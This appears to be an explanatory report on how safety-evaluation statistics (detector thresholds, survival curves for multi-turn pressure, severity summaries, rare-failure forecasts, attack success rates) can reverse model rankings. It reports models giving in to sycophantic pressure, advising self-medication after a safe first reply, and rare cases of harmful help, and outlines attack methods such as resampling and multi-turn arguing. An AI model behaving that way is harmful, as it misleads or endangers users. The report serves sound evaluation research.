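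Tehabsim and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking of detectors, partly because they had to adapt some of them to new models. The 1% threshold depends on only about ten harmless prompts. MTK's AUC may be inflated, because the random seed in its released settings gave the highest average AUC of 50 seeds on Llama 3. Correcting for this would weaken MTK's lead on AUC but would not affect the probe's 24-point lead at the 1% threshold.

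Where the curve is steep, the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate depends heavily on which rate the tester chooses. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of the suffix attacks when it blocked 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% when it blocked 7.6%. A tester who chose 8% instead of 5% would have reported that MTK caught every suffix attack.

### Detectors whose order stays the same

AUC and low-false-positive results sometimes agree. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared five detectors on 670 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones, without any jailbreaks. Three of the detectors, WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are separate language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The other two, Latent Guard and Llorente-Saguer's own detector, are probes. The figures for Llorente-Saguer's detector are averages over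 12 small models.

| Detector | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Llorente-Saguer's probe | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% |

AUC and the miss rate at 1% false positives rank the detectors in the same order, but AUC makes them look much more alike. ShieldGemma's AUC is 0.939 and WildGuard's is 0.998, yet at 1% false positives ShieldGemma misses 70% of harmful requests and WildGuard misses fewer than 1%.

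### Which harmless requests the tester uses

Llorente-Saguer took harmless requests from Alpaca, which contains ordinary instructions, and XSTest, which contains harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Switching from one to the other reverses the order of ShieldGemma and Latent Guard. The next table gives their results on harmful requests from JailbreakBench.

| Harmless requests | Measure | ShieldGemma | Latent Guard | Looks safer |
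|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | AUC | 0.988 | 0.954 | ShieldGemma |
| Alpaca | Caught at 1% false positives | 80.0% | 54.0% | ShieldGemma |
| XSTest | AUC | 0.762 | 0.901 | Latent Guard |
| XSTest | Caught at 1% false positives | 14.5% | 40.0% | Latent Guard |

For ShieldGemma and Latent Guard, the choice of harmless requests matters more than the choice between AUC and a fixed false-positive rate. A third of the harmless requests in the overall comparison came from XSTest, whose questions sound alarming, and such questions are probably much rarer in ordinary chatbot traffic. ShieldGemma might therefore do better on a general chatbot than it did in that comparison, where it came last. Latent Guard could be the better choice for a service used by security researchers or doctors, who ask many harmless questions that sound alarming.

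Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar problem with thresholds. When they set MTK's threshold to block 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, it blocked between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model it protected. On Llama 2, with thresholds set on Dolly, MTK detected 96.5% of jailbreaks and the linear probe detected 95.4%. With thresholds set on real users' prompts, MTK detected 57.0% and the probe 70.5%.

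## Long conversations and the turn at which a model gives way

A chatbot that answers a single question well may still give in when the user argues. Here the attacker's budget is the number of turns in the conversation, each made up of one user message and the model's reply. Turns differ from separate jailbreak attempts because the model reads the whole conversation before each reply, so one concession can lead to another.

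Many of these tests measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Others check whether a model that has withheld dangerous advice keeps withholding it.

### Survival, hazard and censoring

Suppose a judge marks each reply as a hold or a failure, and let $T$ be the turn of the first failure. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, describe conversations with two functions from survival analysis, the statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live:

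$$S(t)=\Pr(T>t),\qquad h(t)=\Pr(T=t\mid T\ge t).$$

The survival curve $S(t)$ is the share of conversations with no failure up to turn $t$, so the safety curve is $1-S(t)$. The hazard $h(t)$ is the chance of a failure at turn $t$ if there has been none so far. A conversation survives to turn $t$ only by getting through every turn on the way, so

$$S(t)=\prod_{u=1}^{t}\,[1-h(u)].$$

If a conversation reaches the test's last turn without a failure, the tester knows only that $T$ is later than that turn, and statisticians call the conversation censored. The usual way to handle censoring is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which calculates the hazard at each turn from the conversations still running, then multiplies the per-turn survival probabilities as above. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies it to dialogues of up to ten turns.

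Suppose 10 of 100 conversations fail at turn 1, a software fault cuts off another 40 before turn 2, and 10 of the remaining 50 fail at turn 2. The hazards are 10% and 20%, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the failure rate by turn 2 is $1-0.9\times0.8=28\%$. Counting the 40 as passes would give 20%, and dropping them would give 33%. The estimate assumes that the 40 would have failed at turn 2 at the same rate as the others. If every conversation runs until it fails or reaches the same final turn, the Kaplan–Meier curve is the share of conversations still safe at each turn.

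### Two models over 20 turns

Suppose model A fails in 25% of conversations at turn 1 and never afterwards, while model B has a 5% hazard at every turn. The mean number of turns survived up to a horizon $H$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}S(t).$$

Statisticians call this the restricted mean survival time. It equals $H \times (1 - \text{average height of the safety curve})$, so it is an area score that gives every turn equal weight.

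| Summary | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate by turn 5 | 25% | 22.6% | B |
| Failure rate by turn 10 | 25% | 40.1% | A |
| Failure rate by turn 20 | 25% | 64.2% | A |
| Mean turns survived, out of 5 | 3.75 | 4.30 | B |
| Mean turns survived, out of 10 | 7.50 | 7.62 | B |
| Mean turns survived, out of 20 | 15.0 | 12.2 | A |
| Median turn of failure | never | 14 | A |

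The failure rates cross between turns 5 and 6, but the mean favours B until the horizon reaches 11 turns, because the mean still includes B's good early turns. A tester who stopped at turn 10 could therefore support B by citing the mean, or A by citing the failure rate at that turn.

### Proportional hazards

Medical trials that measure the time until an event, such as death, almost always compare treatments with a hazard ratio, which is one treatment's hazard divided by the other's. A single ratio describes the whole trial only if the ratio stays constant, an assumption called proportional hazards. If B's hazard were always the same fraction of A's, every factor $1-h(u)$ would be at least as large for B as for A. The product of these factors would be too, so the curves could never cross. In the example, B's hazard is a fifth of A's at turn 1, but after that A's hazard is zero and B's is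 not.

*Restricted mean survival time* (Royston and Parmar, 2013) proposes the restricted mean for trials where the proportional hazards assumption fails. The restricted mean still depends on the horizon, so *Analyzing differences between restricted mean survival time curves using pseudo-values* (Ambrogi, Iacobelli and Andersen, 2022) examines how the difference between two restricted means changes with the horizon.

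Li and colleagues tested the assumption on nine language models. From 700 questions, they kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct and challenged the model up to eight times with messages such as "Are you sure?". They then fitted a Cox model, which multiplies a shared baseline hazard by a constant factor for each feature of the conversation. To check whether the factors are constant, they compared each failing conversation with those still running and looked for a trend over the turns.

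Li and colleagues found a departure from proportional hazards for sudden changes in meaning from one user message to the next (p = 0.03), and a stronger one for the way this effect differs between models (p = 0.003). The nine models' survival curves could therefore cross, but this result doesn't show that any do, and Li and colleagues don't compare the curves.

They also found that a Weibull model predicted failures much better than the Cox model, with an average squared error of 0.18 against 0.34, and put this down partly to the failure of proportional hazards. But a Weibull hazard has the form

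$$h(t)=\frac{k}{\lambda}\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^{k-1},$$

and in their version the features change only $\lambda$, which multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn. The Weibull model therefore assumes proportional hazards too. Some of its advantage may come from its inputs, which summarise a whole conversation. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes the danger in a set of 7,525 attacks capped at eight turns. Every failed attack lasted all eight turns and successful ones averaged 3.3, so any quantity that grows with length gives away the outcome.

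Hazards take different shapes in practice. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran 84,540 trials of a task in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Taking the reward early stands in for a failure here, although the task isn't a safety test. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start, like model A, while GPT-4o-mini had a nearly flat hazard, like model B. Llama-3.1-8B had both an early and a late peak. Different shapes don't guarantee that the curves cross, though. GPT-4o-mini had only 15 failures that the researchers could classify, compared with 4,545 for Gemini, so their curves are unlikely to cross.

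### Twenty-five turns of argument

Early tests of sycophancy in conversation were short. SYCON Bench, introduced in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), has 500 dialogues of five turns each. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the conversations to 25 turns. A language model plays a user who firmly believes something false and picks a new argument after each reply. The tested model fails when it asserts the false belief in its own voice. The table gives results on 100 questions that each contain a false assumption. Tang and colleagues report the mean turn at which conversations ended, and subtracting the failure rate from it gives the mean number of turns survived.

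| Model | Failed by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Mean turns survived, of 5 | Of 10 | Of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 4.4 | 7.4 | 14.1 |

Gemini survives slightly longer than DeepSeek over 5 turns, but DeepSeek survives longer over 10. Gemini's early lead is small enough to be chance. DeepSeek's later lead is much better supported, because between turns 6 and 10 Gemini failed in 42 of its 49 remaining conversations and DeepSeek in 26 of its 50. A five-turn test would have missed this difference, and so would the median, since both models had failed on half the questions by turn 5.

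A larger crossing in the same data means little. The open model Olmo-3-7B has a base version, which has had no chat training, and an instruction-tuned version. The base version fails more often than the tuned one by turn 5 (68% against 57%) but less often by turn 25 (77% against 90%). However, Tang and colleagues count a model that never gives the right answer as failing at turn 1, and this happened on 52 questions for the base version and 37 for the tuned one. On the remaining questions, both versions fail about a third of the time by turn 5. The base version does better later largely because it often repeats one fixed reply, whatever argument it is given.

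On a second set of 100 questions, built around stereotypes, GPT-5.6 Terra had failed on none by turn 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 9. By turn 25 the totals were 20 and 21. The curves don't cross at any of the reported turns, but the gap nearly closes, so a fixed-budget score at turn 25 hides GPT's early advantage. The mean turns survived, 22.4 against 21.3, still reflects it. (Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own results.)

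In other comparisons, the safety curves do not cross. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, tried up to ten multi-turn strategies for getting an agent to carry out each harmful task. They summarised the results with the area under the safety curve, plotted against the number of strategies instead of turns. Their five models ranked in the same order however many strategies the attacker tried.

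### Three turns about medicine

Reversals can appear within three turns. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, wrote 500 conversations in which a user with a serious illness says they will treat themselves and asks which medicine to take. The user then makes much the same request in two fixed follow-ups, worded differently, for instance as a general educational question. A reply counts as unsafe if it helps the user self-treat, such as by naming a drug or a dose. The table covers four of the eight models tested.

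| Model | First reply unsafe | Any reply unsafe | Average over the three turns | Unsafe later, after a safe first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 80.8% | 55.2% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 86.6% | 56.4% | 81.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 90.6% | 73.9% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 97.2% | 67.8% | 96.2% |

Gemini looks 29 points safer than Llama on the first reply but 7 points less safe over the whole conversation. If the three turns are averaged, Gemini looks 6 points safer. The whole-conversation rate is the better guide here, because a user can act on a single unsafe answer. GPT-5.4 Mini also looks less safe than Gemini and DeepSeek on the first reply but safer than both over the whole conversation.

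The last column puts Llama slightly ahead of DeepSeek, although Llama gave unsafe advice in more conversations. The column leaves out 281 of Llama's 500 conversations, nearly all because the first reply was already unsafe, but only 129 of DeepSeek's. A model can therefore improve its score by failing in the first reply, rather than later, on the cases that are hardest for it.

### A mean that leaves out the survivors

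In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested three models in conversations of up to 20 turns with 50 simulated mental-health patients. Failures included promising a patient that they would certainly be fine and agreeing to act as their therapist. The third column below gives the paper's reported average, which covers only conversations in which the model failed. The last column gives the average over all conversations, counting those without a failure as 20 turns each.

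| Model | Failed by turn 20 | Mean turn of failure | Mean turns survived, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.14 | 8.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 9.77 | 10.3 |
| Grok-3 | 78% | 8.69 | 10.4 |

Grok-3 has the earliest mean turn of failure but also the lowest failure rate. It looks like the weakest model because the mean leaves out the 22% of conversations in which it never failed. With those included, Grok-3 lasts as long as Gemini and about two turns longer than DeepSeek.

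### Scripted and adaptive pressure

The patients in that table followed a planned path whatever the model replied. When Cheng and colleagues let the simulated patient adapt to each reply, the overall failure rate hardly changed, from 87.3% to 88%, but the mean turn of failure fell from 9.21 to 4.64. Scoring each conversation only as pass or fail would hide this earlier failure. It would also hide a difference between the models. They all failed in about 88% of the adaptive conversations, but Gemini lasted about 7.0 turns on average, Grok-3 5.1 and DeepSeek 4.7.

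Which attacker looks stronger can also depend on the turn at which success is measured. Tang and colleagues tried weaker versions of their simulated user on DeepSeek V4 Pro. A less capable model with all 24 argument tactics succeeded on 46% of questions by turn 5 and 75% by turn 25. A more capable model limited to four tactics succeeded on 33% by turn 5 and 81% by turn 25. With 100 questions, the six-point gap at turn 25 could easily be due to chance. The gap between adaptive and scripted users is clearer. By turn 5, the full version of the simulated user had succeeded on 50% of questions, compared with 20% for SYCON Bench's fixed scripts.

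Failures don't always rise with more turns when the type of test also changes. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured sycophancy in the reasoning of five models that handle images as well as text, under single-turn and multi-turn pressure. Grok-4.2-Reasoning's sycophancy rate fell from 37% in the single-turn test to 11% in the multi-turn test, the lowest of the five. The best model in the single-turn test, at 18%, did not improve. These results come from two different tests rather than two points on one curve, because a curve of first failures can never fall.

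### Recovery, partial concessions and justified changes of mind

A survival curve stops at the first failure, even if the conversation continues. In Jamil and Schmitt's tests, 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply had a safe third one. Judging only the last reply would lower the overall failure rate from 71.6% to 53.1%, though the eight models would keep the same order. Jamil and Schmitt count these conversations as failures because a user who has read a dose still knows it after the model refuses. Recovery matters more when the model corrects an error before anyone acts on it.

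*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measures recovery separately. Its test of instruction-following ends a conversation only after several failures in a row. Grok-4-Fast followed all its instructions on 5.5 turns per conversation and Llama 4 Maverick on 3.9, but Llama was more likely to get the next turn right after a failure (19% against 16%). SYCON Bench records both the turn at which a model first abandons its position and how many times it changes sides.

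Counting only complete failures also hides partial ones. In one of Tang and colleagues' conversations, the user claimed that people from a particular country are generally thieves, and the model advised the user to "act as if" everyone there was out to get them. The judge recorded this reply as a hold because the model had not stated the stereotype as a fact. Tang and colleagues therefore also score each reply from 0 to 4 and average the scores over the 25 turns.

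Some changes of mind aren't failures. *FIGS* (2026) points out that SYCON Bench's users never offer a good reason to change position, so a model that ignored all evidence would get a perfect score. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found a related problem in tests with a right answer, where a single rate of changed answers combines cases where a model corrects its own mistake with cases where it gives in. It also found that the ranking of eleven models when the user stated an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking when the user merely questioned the answer.

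## Averages, percentiles and rare severe failures

The summaries so far mostly count failures, but failures also differ in how much harm they do. A test that scores severity produces a range of scores across scenarios, and how the tester summarises those scores can change which model looks safer, even when every model faces the same attacker with the same budget.

### The behavioural audit

Anthropic's behavioural audit looks for harmful or surprising behaviour in a wide range of simulated situations. For the Opus 4.6 card in February, the audit used about 770 short scenario descriptions. An auditor, a Claude model without the usual safety training, acted out each scenario with the model under test. It could play the user, write the model's instructions, invent tool results, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. Each scenario was run three times, for a total of about 2,400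 investigations per model. A scoring model then marked every transcript from 1 to 10 on more than twenty qualities, such as sycophancy and cooperation with misuse, and Anthropic averaged the marks.

Anthropic warns that these averages mix up severity and frequency. A model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons 25% of the time could score about the same as one that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party. For example, if help with weapons scores 10, help with the sabotage scores 3 and a refusal scores 1, the first model averages 3.25 and the second averages 3.

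An appendix to the card therefore includes histograms, which show how often the scorer gave each mark. The weapons model would have a thick bar at 1 and a thinner one at 10, while the party model would have a single bar at 3. Bar thickness is on a logarithmic scale so that rare marks stay visible. If one transcript in 1,000 scores 10 instead of 1, the average rises by 0.009, too little to notice on a bar chart of averages, but the histogram gains a bar at 10.

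When Anthropic staff read Opus 4.6's transcripts themselves, they found rare cases where it gave significant help with making explosives or illegal drugs, even though its average for misaligned behaviour was comparable to that of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best previous model on this measure. Anthropic had also learned from an earlier exercise, with models deliberately trained to misbehave, that it could not always tell a dangerous model from a merely erratic one by scores alone.

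By July, Anthropic was reporting separate scores for chemical weapons, biological weapons, fraud and other kinds of harm. This stops a party prank from counting the same as a weapon. But each score is still an average, and the appendices to the July and September cards have no histograms.

Even a separate score may not measure severity. When Opus 5's safety classifiers pass requests to the older Opus 4.8, the combined system scores worse for help with cyberattacks than Opus 5 alone. Anthropic still considers the combined system safer, because Opus 4.8 is less capable and its help would do less damage. Anthropic also says that at such low scores the audit mostly measures willingness to help. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about capability that the audit score doesn't include.

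### Two models and 100 scenarios

Suppose a tester scores two models on 100 scenarios, from 0 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic). Model A scores 2 on every scenario. Model B scores 0 on 97 of them and 10 on the other three.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 0.3 | B |
| 95th percentile | 2 | 0 | B |
| 98th percentile | 2 | 10 | A |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 2 | 6 | A |
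| Mean of the worst 20% | 2 | 1.5 | B |
| Maximum | 2 | 10 | A |

The 95th percentile here is the score that 95 of the 100 scenarios do not exceed. It does not reflect how bad the other five are, so model B could score 10 on all five without changing it.

The mean of the worst 5% is called the expected shortfall, or conditional value-at-risk. If $s_{(1)}\ge s_{(2)}\ge\dots\ge s_{(n)}$ are the scores in order from worst to best, the expected shortfall over the worst $k$ scenarios is

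$$\text{ES}_k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_{(i)}.$$

Expected shortfall is the maximum when $k=1$ and the mean when $k=n$. Model B's three failures add up to 30, so its expected shortfall is $30/k$ for $k \ge 3$, which equals A's score of 2 at $k=15$. Model A therefore looks safer if the tester averages over fewer than 15 of the worst scenarios, and B looks safer above that number.

These scores can also be drawn as a curve for each model, with severity on the horizontal axis and the share of scenarios at least that severe on the vertical axis. A's curve stays at 100% up to a severity of 2 and then drops to zero, while B's stays at 3% up to 10. The area under each curve is the model's mean severity. The curves cross at 2, so neither model is safer at every severity.

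The mean and the expected shortfall also treat a 10 as five times as bad as a 2. If a 10 is more than about 33 times as bad, B's three severe failures outweigh A's 100 minor ones, and model A causes less harm on average. Someone comparing chemical weapons with party pranks would surely choose a ratio far above 33. The percentiles and the maximum depend only on the order of the scores, so the ratio does not affect them.

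Expected shortfall also depends on which scenarios are tested. If the tester adds 400 scenarios on which both models score 0, the worst 5% grows from 5 scenarios to 25. Model B's expected shortfall falls from 6 to 1.2 while A's stays at 2, so B now looks safer although neither model has changed. The behavioural audit has this problem in practice because its scorer marks nearly every transcript on every quality, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. Anthropic says the absolute scores are therefore often hard to interpret and are useful mainly for comparing models. An expected shortfall for chemical weapons should include only scenarios that give the model an opportunity to help with them.

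The mean suits small harms that add up across many users. The maximum or a narrow expected shortfall suits harms where one failure could be disastrous, but both depend on very few results. For example, if model B's true rate of severe failures is 3%, about 5% of fresh sets of 100 scenarios will contain no severe failures. On such a set, B would score 0 on every summary in the table and look safer than A on all of them.

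### What a clean result rules out

If a model fails at rate $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to well-known safety benchmarks. A model with no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%. For the largest test in the analysis, which has 2,100 prompts, that upper limit falls to 0.14%.

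If the 2,400 investigations in the audit of Opus 4.6 were independent, the limit for a behaviour that never appeared would be about 0.12%. But three runs of the same scenario are likely to turn out alike. If they always did, the audit would amount to 770 tests and the limit would be 0.39%.

The next table, from Kaur's analysis, shows how often a model with a given failure rate would pass every test.

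| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur concludes that benchmarks are useful for common failures and nearly useless for very rare ones. To measure this, Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the failure rate is $p$ and that it is half of $p$. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

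$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

With 520 prompts and $p=1\%$, the likelihood ratio is 0.07, so finding no failures cuts the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one by a factor of about 14. With $p=0.1\%$, the ratio is 0.77, so the same result is hardly any evidence. At 0.01%, even a twofold change in the odds would take nearly 14,000 prompts.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. At a 1% rate with 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much information. Both results favour the lower rate in that case, because a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even one failure is fewer than expected. When failures are rarer, a single one matters much more. At 0.01%, one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result lowers them by less than 3%.

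Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. A ranking based on rare failures will therefore often depend on luck unless the models' failure rates are very different.

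Besides using larger benchmarks, testers can employ an expert who adapts to the model's answers and may find in one campaign what thousands of fixed prompts would miss. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, about as much as they would after a clean result on 4,400 fixed prompts at a 0.1% failure rate. But if the campaign would also break 85% of safe models, a failed campaign lowers the odds by only a third. To weigh the result, testers need to know how often the same campaign breaks models already known to be unsafe or safe, but developers rarely report these rates.

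The rule of three also applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Anthropic chooses audit scenarios for what they might reveal, so a 1% failure rate in them does not mean a 1% failure rate in real conversations. In its September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests.

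### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

One approach is to measure how close a model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it is harmful.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities often follow

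$$-\log Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-k}.$$

They estimate $c$ and $k$ from the ten highest probabilities in a small test, then use the formula to predict the highest probability among many more queries. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations.

In an invented example, a tester measures models E and F on up to 1,000 queries and uses the formula for the last two rows.

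| Queries | Highest probability, model E | Highest probability, model F | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | E |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 2 million | E |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 470,000 | F |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 127,000 | F |

Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\log Q$ by 0.8 for model E and by 0.9 for model F. E therefore looks safer throughout the test but will probably have worse failures after release.

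Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both without chat training. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the test sizes they tried, from 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

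The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, across all test sizes. The 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. In most of these cases the forecast and the actual probability were both tiny, but errors this large could easily hide a tenfold difference like the one between E and F.

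The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

They mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings of the same information. Measuring the chance of any harmful answer takes many samples per query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. If $q$ is the altered model, $p$ the original, and $h(x)$ equals 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise,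 the estimate from $m$ answers is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the model's weights.

Angell and colleagues also found a reversal that appears only when testers look for rare harmful answers. They asked several models the same 313 harmful questions, without a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when they answered once, always choosing the most likely next word. With repeated random sampling, Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per question. After 10,000, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions and Qwen to 63.9%.

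Small changes in wording can shift these probabilities a lot. For one question about spreading hostility to foreigners, Qwen's chance of a harmful answer was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst of 25 rewordings, none of which was designed as an attack. A low probability on one wording is therefore poor evidence of how the model will respond to users who word the same request differently.

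A forecast can also fail if the test lacks a whole kind of request. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used Jones and colleagues' method on real user prompts marked as toxic to predict the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

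A kind of request may be common enough to appear after release but too rare to appear in the test, in which case the highest test scores contain no information about it. Jones and colleagues generated the queries for each substance from a single prompt, so their tests probably had fewer such gaps. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures become predictable from a small test. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60 without making the worst failures more likely.

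The best method for estimating rare failures also depends on which errors a tester most wants to avoid. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated how often small language models would produce particular words, with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the paper's own method was more accurate than an older one on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. The older method could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

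## When two attack success rates can be compared

Several reversals in the earlier cases depend on one broken scenario or a handful of test questions, and others could depend on which judge graded the answers. A reversal only helps someone choose a model if it reflects a difference between the models rather than a flaw in the test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for comparing two attack success rates and argues that many published comparisons don't meet them.

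### Two conditions

People use an attack success rate, measured on one set of tests, to estimate the chance that a certain kind of attack would succeed on a certain kind of request. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, testers have to define that chance by specifying what counts as a success, which harmful requests attackers are likely to make, and what resources and constraints the attackers have.

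The first condition, conceptual coherence, requires that the two underlying chances of attack success be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. Measurement validity requires that each measured rate accurately estimate its own chance.

Two models' attack success rates may not be comparable even if both models took the same test. If one developer's training data included the benchmark, for instance, the results no longer mean the same thing for both models. A test can also include harmless requests, and a model can then look safer by refusing them. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests, which included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Models complied with between 31% and 52% of the set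 without any attack. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

### Why more options give higher rates

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for the GCG attack. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It drew eight answers at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring program picked the most harmful-looking one. GCG got one answer per request, after 500 steps of search. A model that complies with a request on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of complying at least once in 392 tries, so the two percentages measure different things.

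When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the rate over 49 answers rose as the settings became more random. At a very random setting, they also sent 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge. Much of that jailbreak's apparent strength may therefore have come from the number of tries.

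The same problem arises when testers combine several attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues call the two worst-case scores defined earlier "best", the success rate of the single strongest attack, and "top", the share of requests that at least one attack breaks. Adding an attack can't lower either score, and the top rate can rise quickly. If each attack has an independent 10% chance of breaking each request, the top rate is 41% with 5 attacks and 88% with 20, so two equally safe models would look very different if they were tested with different numbers of attacks.

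Testers often pick the attack with the highest success rate and report that rate on the same requests, which biases it upward. If 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 10%, the highest rate measured on 100 requests would be about 16% on average, but the chosen attack would average only 10% on new requests. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the attack on one set of requests and measuring its success rate on another.

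### Judges that treat models differently

Let $r$ be the true success rate, $h$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the judge's false-positive rate, the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. The measured rate for a single attempt is then, on average,

$$hr+f(1-r).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly but makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. The values of $h$ and $f$ below follow from their numbers.

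| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes recognised ($h$) | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks counted as successes ($f$) | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model A looks 14 points safer although the models are equally safe. Similar errors may have affected results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used two judges to grade one attack on two Claude models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

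If testers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for $r$:

$$r=\frac{\text{measured rate}-f}{h-f}.$$

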